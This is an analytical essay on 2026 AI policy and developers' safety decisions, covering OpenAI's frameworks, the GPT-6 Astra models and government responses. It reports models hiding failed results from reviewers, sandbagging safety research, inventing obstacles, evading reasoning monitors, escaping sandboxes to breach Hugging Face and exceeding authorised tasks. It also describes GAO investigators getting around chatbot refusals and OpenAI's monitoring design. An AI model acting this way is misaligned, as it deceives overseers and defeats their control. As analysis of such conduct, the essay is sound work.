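Three days earlier, on 30 November, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that AI was moving towards systems that could build their own successors without human involvement, and that humans "must always retain control". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists the four guardrails he wants governments to agree on. The first is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The second and third are transparency about risks and independent checks on developers. The fourth, making AI a force for good, includes keeping it out of the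 hands of "bad actors".

Burnham plans to seek agreement on a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. Two days before the hearing, he spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and pressed them on what their own research was showing.

Burnham drew his warning from *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which the institute's leaders had sent him the day before. According to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026), they wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed these techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports a blunter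 admission that nobody yet knows how to make sure a model always does what its developers want.

This statement concerns misalignment and rested partly on the institute's own tests. Faisal reports that staff evaluating OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra found it hiding failed results from reviewers. The model also missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed, and in 51% when it could see the chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces as it works. It suspected that it was being tested in 85% of runs. Faisal does not describe how the tests were set up, and the missed violations might reflect incompetence or concealment. The 85% figure is worrying for a different reason, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards.

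Britain's firmest measures address cyberattacks. Burnham said AI tools had assisted an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before. He also said November had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks than the previous six months combined. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would toughen fines. The latest Budget added £500 million for several purposes, including testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so it is impossible to tell how much will go to research on control. For now, human control of AI depends on an international agreement that other governments have yet to negotiate.

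Trump is unlikely to be an easy partner. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press story, contrasts Burnham's position with Trump's September post that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. But Trump is not opposed to all international discussion of AI, since he and Xi Jinping had agreed on talks about it that month.

### Breaches for which companies answer

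In an October interview reported by MeriTalk, Clayton said of AI that hacks websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." He rejected the idea that an AI system's autonomy could excuse its developer. He had told Anthropic to help the organisations its model had affected, patch their systems and prevent a recurrence.

This approach has much in its favor. It removes an obvious excuse, and it works without anyone having to settle what an AI system wants or whether it wants anything. Companies that pay for the damage their agents do also have a reason to find out why the agents did it.

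A report designed around a breach mainly records which systems the intruder reached, which flaws it used, what data it took and when someone fixed the problem. Those facts are most of what a defender needs after a criminal break-in, but in an incident like the one at OpenAI they leave out the training that made the agents so persistent. OpenAI volunteered some of this information when it wrote that training had reinforced attempts to probe for hidden files, but none of the plans announced by early December would clearly require another company to do the same.

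The task force's list has no specific category for deception by a model. Breaches and hacks are intrusions, whoever commits them, and a jailbreak is something a user does to a model. A model that hides failed results from its reviewers, as the British institute reported of GPT-6.2 Astra, would have to come under "other issues". California's SB 53 is more specific, since its reporting duty covers some cases of deception.

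Clayton's instruction to prevent a recurrence could in principle force companies to investigate causes, but the easiest way to prevent one is to strengthen the sandbox. Stix and colleagues recommend doing so, and it is worthwhile, but it leaves the model's tendency intact. The same behavior could then appear somewhere with weaker containment, such as a customer's network.

Combining the reporting system with law enforcement may make companies less candid about what causes incidents. The task force that wants early warnings is also bringing prosecutors and consumer-protection officials into one committee. A company's lawyers will probably prefer to describe an incident as a misconfigured test than to write that training taught the model to ignore limits, even if both are true. Aviation has long had a similar problem, and many countries address it by separating crash investigators from the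 officials who punish airlines. Hoefer argues, correctly, that AI harms will be easier to handle if everyone works from a shared factual record, but that record will be less useful for preventing misalignment if it leaves out how training contributed.

Security officials might not fill this gap even if they designed the tests themselves. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, predicts that the companies, left to themselves, would measure whether AI can develop itself automatically, how capable it is in hacking, biology and chemistry, and how controllable and aligned it is. He thinks national security agencies would more likely ask whether a model could produce classified insights.

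Nguyen calls the companies' choices narrow and wants a "national security bridge" to help set priorities, using a body such as Sandia National Laboratories. He is right that nobody will trust companies to judge themselves. But if his prediction holds, the companies would prioritize alignment and the security officials would prioritize other concerns. Giving the officials more influence over standards might then make alignment a lower priority, much as the sidelining claim supposes. His article is one former official's forecast and does not show that this has happened.

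### Did the agents have aims of their own?

A sceptic can reasonably reject the word "rogue", which suggests a machine with purposes of its own. In each of these cases, people had given the agents the goal. OpenAI's agents were trying to solve exercises, the British institute's were working on a hacking challenge, and Anthropic's was filling out a form. None of the published accounts describes an agent that wanted power or its own survival. On this view, the incidents were containment failures by people who had given persistent software an objective and too much access, and talk of misaligned machines mostly helps companies make negligence sound stranger and more impressive.

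The evidence gives some support to sceptics of the rogue-AI story. Two of the three incidents happened under deliberately loose conditions. Public accounts also concentrate on the runs that went wrong, and of the accounts of these three incidents, only the British institute's gives the total number of runs. An OpenAI agent wrote that its attack was potentially out of scope, which is evidence that it had represented the limit in some way, but a model's written reasoning may not accurately reflect what produced its behaviour.

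However, misalignment in the broad sense doesn't require an agent to have its own aims, and nobody at Anthropic intended to apply for visas. The main disagreement is about the cause. If the container is entirely at fault, better containers will fix the problem, and a security policy that ignores alignment loses little. But if training has made models inclined to get around obstacles, the problem will also occur in other settings.

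The evidence favours the second explanation, though not overwhelmingly. Similar behaviour appeared in models at two companies and at a government institute, in settings as different as a hacking contest and a visa form. The hidden test results are also hard to explain as mere overeagerness to finish what people ask, because concealing a failure doesn't complete the task. A sceptic could say that training rewarded the model for appearing to succeed, without any secret purpose. That may well be true, but it would still be a defect in the model that a sandbox could not repair.

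Officials can act on containment without choosing between the two explanations, but they need to at least bet on one to decide how much to spend on changing how companies train their models.

### Weapons, criminals and the new Congress

Officials continued to focus on misuse throughout the autumn. In his annual threat update on 13 October, a year after he spoke about autonomous systems, McCallum warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons, though he said that what he feared had not yet happened. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) also reports that MI5 had set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre, which draws on the AI Security Institute's expertise.

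His concern had some basis. The institute had reported in December 2025 that frontier models exceeded its expert benchmark on open-ended biology questions, though they still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish. Anthropic had flagged five cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which people used Claude for biological work with potential weapons applications, without claiming that those people meant any harm.

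On the same day as McCallum's speech, the US Justice Department wrote a memorandum creating its own Super Intelligence Task Force. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a law firm's analysis, quotes the task force's purpose as preventing misuse by foreign states, transnational criminal organisations and individuals or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. This focus is natural for prosecutors, who look for offenders. But an agent that breaks into a network without anyone intending it fits the list poorly unless a company's carelessness is an offence, and much of federal computer-crime law requires intent.

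The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits and investigates for Congress. Its report *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), released in November, describes how investigators posed as ordinary users of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini that spring. They assigned each chatbot one of two scenarios, a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. All four at first refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got around these safeguards with common techniques. Within 12 hours, each chatbot had produced a plan that experts judged viable.

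Anthropic correctly objected that GAO had set no baseline. Without a comparison group using only books and a search engine, the tests cannot measure uplift. They do show that a persistent user could get past the refusals.

GAO's results also show how talk of "control" can confuse misuse with misalignment. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) quotes Kevin Walsh, who worked on the report, as saying the results were evidence that the products "are not fully in the control of the companies". He described the technology as a step before Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films. But the chatbots were following their users' instructions, and the problem was that they did so when they should have refused. A legislator who hears that AI is out of control and demands better refusals would address GAO's finding but do nothing about the autonomous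 agents of that summer.

Maggie Hassan, the Democratic senator who requested the report, will likely influence which of these Congress takes up. FedScoop expects her to lead the Senate's homeland security committee once Democrats take control of both chambers. She has said that one of the committee's first hearings will be on AI safety and that she will look into requiring more rigorous testing. She described the danger as a terrorist logging on and leaving with a playbook.

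*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) takes a more balanced approach, calling for a government scale of AI hazards that covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with stronger safeguards at each higher level. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the scale within six months and test it against real incidents. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as Pentagon staff do in weapons factories, instead of arriving after something has gone wrong.

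Such examiners could see training records that an incident form would leave out. Whether they looked for the causes of misaligned behaviour would depend on how the scale defined a loss-of-control hazard. Most of the agencies that would write that definition know far more about measuring what a dangerous thing can do than about measuring what a model tends to do unprompted.

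## Misalignment in developers' risk decisions, 2025–2026

In September 2026 OpenAI withheld GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking abilities from most customers, keeping them for selected users. It also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due out in October, because the model had done badly in tests of honesty and of staying within its instructions. Developers' frameworks from 2023 and 2024 would not clearly have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. By September 2026 developers had begun to add misalignment to their frameworks, but incidents and their own observations of their models seem to have influenced them more than the frameworks did.

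### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, divides dangerous capabilities into two groups. Under the framework, OpenAI tests for "tracked" capabilities before every major release and must put safeguards in place once a model crosses a threshold. It studies "research" capabilities but has not set thresholds for them. The table compares this version with the first and with how OpenAI applied the framework to GPT-6 Astra.

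| OpenAI's rules | Risk domains | Thresholds | Safeguards promised | Autonomy as a capability? | Misalignment as a propensity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Cyber, CBRN, persuasion, model autonomy | Low, medium, high and critical | Release only at medium or below and further development only at high or below, both scored after safeguards | Yes, with its own scale | One condition at the critical level, with no test |
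| April 2025 | Tracked: biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement. Research: five others | High and critical | Sufficient safeguards before release at high, and during development at critical | Self-improvement tracked, long-range autonomy and self-replication left to research | Two research categories, plus safeguards against a misaligned model at high in cyber |
| Practice with GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Cyber, whether a person or the model causes the harm | Critical in cyber | Stronger refusals, limited access, isolated research systems, monitoring | Part of the critical cyber threshold | Alignment tests that can block internal use |

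OpenAI tracked a risk only if it met five criteria. Four closely resembled those in Meta's framework from ten weeks earlier, and the fifth was that evaluators could measure the capability. Meta's framework was the only influence OpenAI named for the criteria, though the company said it also took feedback from academics, industry bodies and, where appropriate, the US government and its partners.

OpenAI split its old model autonomy category into three: self-improvement, long-range autonomy and self-replication. It tracked self-improvement because a sudden acceleration in AI research could outrun the company's ability to oversee its models. It moved the other two to its research categories, on the grounds that nobody had yet worked out the threats well enough. The White House commitments of 2023 had listed self-replication alongside biological weapons, so a control risk appears to have lost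 priority to weapons risks.

But OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the research group in the same revision. It explained that much of the relevant knowledge is classified, so a company cannot fully study the danger on its own. A developer that was only following officials' interest in weapons would be unlikely to have demoted the kind that governments know best. The measurability criterion explains both moves.

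The revision also gave misalignment more room than before. OpenAI defined two of the research categories, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, as an "ability and propensity", so they covered what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. It also separated two ways in which harm could come about, through a malicious user or through a misaligned model acting on its own, and listed different safeguards for each. Against a misaligned model, the company could show that:

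- the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously;
- it applies human values in new situations and shows minimal signs of deception;
- it follows instructions reliably, even vague ones;
- people and other AI systems watching it would detect and prevent harm;
- restricted permissions leave it no way to do the harm.

OpenAI required misalignment safeguards at only one threshold: a model rated "high" in cyber needed them before large-scale use inside the company. A model rated "high" in biology needed protection against misuse and theft, and one rated "high" in self-improvement needed only security controls. OpenAI also listed a report on misalignment safeguards as a "potential response" for any highly capable model that could act alone for long periods. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early review, credited the company with fixing a "deeply confused" approach to misuse and listed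 the research categories under "Noncentral stuff".

OpenAI had a good reason for singling out cyber. It feared that a model able to hack and work alone for long periods might get past the sandboxes and monitoring that constrained it, which would undermine the company's defences against every other risk. Fifteen months later, its agents got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had described the danger in advance but had not protected all of its research systems against it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company admitted that it had never monitored the model that escaped.

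### Revisions against the political current

In the United States, developers paid more attention to misalignment as the federal government paid less, so Google DeepMind and OpenAI cannot have been responding to a new federal demand. Google DeepMind added deceptive alignment to its framework two weeks after Trump revoked Biden's main AI order, and OpenAI revised its own framework ten weeks later. In June 2025 the administration dropped autonomy from its list of risks to test.

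Developers may have been responding late to the demands of 2024, or to Britain's testing institute, which kept working on loss of control. The simpler explanation is that their products had changed. OpenAI wrote that its systems were "increasingly agentic" and would soon be capable of severe harm, and developers have more reason to worry about the inclinations of an agent that acts for hours than about those of a chatbot. Even Meta later added loss of control to the risks it considers.

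### What outside assessors found

The SaferAI study by Stelling and colleagues, published in December 2025, shows that the twelve frameworks were still far from binding anyone. It contains 780 judgements of the frameworks, each supported by quotations and reasons. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The study also gives a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get by matching the best practice among the twelve on each criterion.

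| Area | Peer ceiling | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% |
| Treating risks | 54% | 21% |
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Overall | 54% | 18% |

Even the best practice in the industry was weak in risk analysis, and weaker than in any other area. In this area, Stelling and colleagues looked for paired thresholds, under which a model that reaches a stated level of danger must have safeguards of a stated strength, or the company pauses. Such a pair is easy to imagine for misuse. If a model raises novices' success at some dangerous task by a certain number of percentage points, its safeguards must withstand a certain share of jailbreak attempts. A misalignment pair would need a measured rate at which the model breaks its limits and a maximum rate that the company would accept.

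Most companies scored near zero on committing to look for risks they had not already listed, and relied on fixed categories such as CBRN weapons and hacking. That gap probably matters more for misalignment than for weapons, because the ways to build a chemical weapon are fairly well known, but developers often don't anticipate the bad behavior their models learn.

On governance, seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk. The researchers also found that some companies had weakened commitments in later versions without clearly justifying the change. These scores measure whether a company has written a commitment down, not whether the commitment is good or kept, and the scoring involved judgement.

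The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated frameworks during 2025, and notes that most such risk management remained voluntary. It also reports that several developers added safeguards to models released that year, after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Weapons risks were thus already changing products while the frameworks still treated misalignment mostly as a research topic. The report warns that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use, which weakens tests of behaviour in particular.

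### The pauses of summer 2026

The first pause came after OpenAI's own staff, during limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks, noticed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company suspended access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, one day after it began stopping the runs behind the Hugging Face break-in, so the suspension and much of the repair work must have come earlier. OpenAI held back the model because of misalignment, without an official asking and, as far as its account shows, without an outside victim.

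The break-in led to much broader measures. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. Staff then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. The company also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

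A different danger emerged during this work. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the company's highest level of hacking ability. OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the break-in, which was mainly the work of an internal research model comparable in scale to the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August and held back some smaller experimental runs for longer.

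In OpenAI's new monitoring system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (roughly, every word fragment) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to slower and more expensive automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. If these find a likely breach of an important security boundary, the system alerts three teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI previously monitored mainly internal deployments and frontier training runs, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools.

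The company estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models. In 2023 it had promised its Superalignment team a fifth of its computing, but insiders said the team never received that share. The two figures are shares of different totals, and the new computing goes more to watching models than to research on aligning them. But the models may now run only if they are monitored, so managers cannot use that computing for something else without dropping the rule.

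Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented these changes as a broader tightening of standards, not simply a reaction to the breach. A company would naturally prefer that account, but the order of events only partly supports it. The first pauses came directly after the break-in, and OpenAI cited both the incident and Astra's test results in explaining why it had slowed down.

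OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team, which had run the framework, and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary dated 16 August. Critics saw this as weakening oversight, as they had seen the end of the Superalignment team in 2024. This time, however, OpenAI was spending more on monitoring and demanding stronger evidence of alignment in the same month, so the team's dissolution reveals little about the company's priorities.

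### GPT-6 Astra: released with limits

On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra "critical" in cyber, the first of its models at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen the material in training, so its staff built a new test from 20 more recent, serious flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on that test too, and found and used two previously unreported flaws. In another assessment it built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file.

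OpenAI then treated misuse and misalignment separately, as its 2025 framework had begun to do. It guarded against criminals by training Astra to refuse more reliably. The model turned down 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also limited advanced security work to a small group of testers and planned a wider programme for defenders later.

To guard against misbehaviour by the model itself, OpenAI used behavioural tests and live monitoring. One test grew out of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI took the hardest exercises from the set its agents had been working on and placed "honeypots", or bait, in the surrounding security infrastructure to see whether a stuck model would attack the infrastructure instead of doing its task. Without the safeguards used on public products, GPT-5.6 Sol took the bait in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI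 did not state the number of tests when it announced this result. If it ran 100, a model that takes the bait 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of never taking it (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

Stelling and colleagues distinguish three arguments a developer can make for a model's safety: that it lacks the dangerous ability, that controls would stop it from doing harm, or that it is unlikely to try. Astra's hacking scores ruled out the first argument, so OpenAI depended on the other two, and its own evidence about them was mixed. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misaligned behaviour roughly half as often as its predecessor, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

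But Astra was also harder to monitor. It had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating. It could also deliberately underperform without being caught when testers told it to. OpenAI disclosed this on 3 September, the day it released the model, and stressed that the findings came mostly from tests in which people had told Astra to evade detection. The company evidently decided that better behaviour outweighed weaker monitoring, but evidence of good behaviour is less reliable when a model is good at hiding bad behaviour.

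OpenAI later found a real instance of this concern. Its researchers noticed Astra adding needless preliminary steps to safety research, abandoning solutions that worked, and reporting obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by a commentator who writes as thezvi, quotes results from a test on otherwise matched coding tasks. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria when the task was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities work. In most of the sessions that first raised concern, Astra's reasoning contained no obvious decision to hold back, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

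Nobody has shown that Astra was pursuing a strategy. Marcus Williams, quoted by thezvi, thinks the model may find such tasks suspicious but not want to refuse openly. If he is right, training the model to avoid dangerous requests may have made it less candid about work that merely looked dangerous. A safeguard against misuse would then have caused a small misalignment, but so far the only support for this is one plausible explanation.

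OpenAI's handling of Astra also tested its written framework. In 2025 the company had promised to halt development at the critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026 it was still planning a revision. Some Astra training was continuing under stricter controls, while a significant number of other workloads stayed paused. OpenAI could argue that it had specified the safeguards by then, or that it had not yet confirmed Astra's critical rating. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether it kept the promise, a weakness Stelling and colleagues had found in frameworks generally.

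### GPT-6.1 Astra: shelved

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

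Part of the cause may have been an attempt to make the product better. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that the model had improved at avoiding "laziness", or stopping before a task was finished. Jain described the difficulty of keeping an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles. Customers want persistent agents, but persistence was also what made the agents in the Hugging Face break-in so dangerous.

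OpenAI could not have solved this problem by restricting the model to trusted customers. In principle, it could have released the model with much narrower permissions, but OpenAI had designed it to handle complex tasks with less human help, and tight limits would have removed much of the reason to buy it.

The decision had commercial drawbacks for OpenAI. It came just before the company's annual developer conference and on the day that Anthropic launched a competing model, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. But these drawbacks were bearable because OpenAI was cancelling an update, not its only flagship model. It had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, and it planned to keep the new base model and retrain it with rewards for the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release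 over deceptive behavior*.

It is harder to know how much official pressure contributed. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on "rogue AI", and Florida's attorney general had asked a state court to stop OpenAI from going ahead with new models without outside oversight. The White House accord followed one day later. But neither the hearing nor the lawsuit required OpenAI to apply a particular alignment test, and Jain's reported explanation concerned only the model's behaviour. Jackson (2026) called the decision "seemingly unilateral" in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited the company for it, and argued that a private company should not be the one to make it.

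### GPT-6.2 and the missing pass mark

OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Its system card shows how differently the company still handles dangerous capabilities and misalignment. In the passages quoted by thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI gave each capability a rating with defined consequences:

- critical in cybersecurity;
- high in biological and chemical risk;
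- high in AI self-improvement, a first for a model that it released to the public.

OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra's alignment with GPT-6 Astra's instead of rating it. The two models performed similarly on most of the tests, but GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of test awareness and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

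Leaving obstacles out of a report resembles one of the faults for which OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra seven weeks earlier. The fault may have been milder this time, or better results elsewhere may have outweighed it. In the explanations reporters relayed in September, OpenAI gave no figure for its threshold, so outsiders can only guess at the standard from the outcomes. The results fit a rule that a new model must behave about as well as the one already on sale. This rule is sensible for one release but weak over many, because each model is more capable than the last and can do more damage with the same bad habits. Thezvi adds that if a new model is better at recognising tests, equal scores may mean that it behaves worse in real use.

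The British institute's tests of the same model give some support to that worry, because the model hid failed results from reviewers. OpenAI knew about a related problem and released the model anyway, with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. It also increased monitoring and checked alignment because of the self-improvement rating, although its 2025 framework had required only security controls at that rating.

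On misuse, OpenAI reported in the same document that the new models had become easier to jailbreak, and it responded by adjusting the boundary at which they refused high-risk requests. Thezvi thought this only partly solved the problem. Still, OpenAI could change that boundary quickly, and it had nothing comparable for a model that gives an incomplete account of its own work.

### Changes since October

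OpenAI had paused training again in September, after an agent bypassed its network restrictions. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company resumed training its most capable systems only shortly before the November release, after cutting off their internet access.

OpenAI also revised its Model Spec, the public document describing how its models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the 29 October version centers on following what people intend rather than just the literal wording of their instructions. OpenAI admitted that its current models did not fully meet this standard. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists a post from the same day on how the company detects misalignment, and a 9 November announcement of a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads. The page also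 lists posts about misuse, such as one on "false front" operations.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the company's approach by stage. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes. Before and during internal use, it tests their alignment and monitors their behaviour. It adds protection against misuse at scale only at public release. Under this plan, misalignment matters earlier in a model's life than misuse, because a model can cause trouble before it has customers.

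Anthropic has also slowed some of its work. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian account of reporting by Axios, says the company delayed a stage of pre-training, the first phase of training, to strengthen safety. In November Anthropic also announced tighter rules for evaluations, including a temporary suspension of some tests that had given models internet access. thezvi remarked that Anthropic had earlier had to rewind the training of its Mythos model because of an alignment mistake, which the company described in its own risk report. This claim is second-hand, but if it is accurate, Anthropic also gave up training progress to correct misalignment without waiting for an outside complaint.

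More than two dozen people with knowledge of the discussions told Axios that Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased models were more capable than anything on the market and harder to control. Staff were debating whether to keep such models in-house or to stop training more advanced ones. Neither company has announced a general halt. Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model in-house does not remove the risk, which the summer's break-ins had already shown. OpenAI published a statement by its chief scientist that it will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but did not say what would make this necessary.

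### What moved developers most

The table lists the main decisions of 2026 with the reasons that the companies gave or that reporters attributed to them.

| When | Decision | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before 20 July | OpenAI suspends internal access to a long-running model | Failures that staff saw in use |
| July and August | OpenAI pauses research workloads and some training | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking results |
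| September | OpenAI limits GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities at release | Tests of capability |
| September | OpenAI pauses training and tool use for its most capable models | An agent that got past network restrictions |
| September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Tests of alignment |
| Reported in November | Anthropic delays a stage of pre-training | Strengthening safety |

The companies did not list official demands among these reasons, but they chose which reasons to publish and had an interest in seeming to act on principle. The hearing, the lawsuit and the talks that led to the White House accord must have given them more reason to avoid another break-in. But officials would have had to act very quickly to cause the first pauses in July, and one model was suspended before the break-in became OpenAI's main concern.

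OpenAI's tests determined which model it limited and which it cancelled, but incidents seem to have determined how much weight it gave those tests. OpenAI had identified the danger in its 2025 framework, yet it left some tool-using runs unmonitored until agents had attacked another company. It then accepted a 20% monitoring cost on the models it covered and based one of its alignment tests on the incident. On this evidence, incidents influenced developers' decisions most, their own tests came second, and official demands came a distant third.

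The July suspension is the best evidence against that ranking, because it shows that OpenAI was willing to restrict a model based only on its own observations. But the case was small. It involved limited internal use, and the company soon restored limited access. It is unknown whether OpenAI would have cancelled a public release for similar reasons before the break-in, because no such case became public.

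In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, suggests a commercial motive. He accepts that many of the companies' views on safety are sincere, but says cheaper open-weight models, many of them Chinese, threaten their business. Strict rules could help the leading American companies keep their position. This may explain why they ask governments for regulation, but it explains much less well why OpenAI cancelled its own product while a competitor was launching one, unless the company thought a public failure by an untrustworthy agent would harm it more than the delay.
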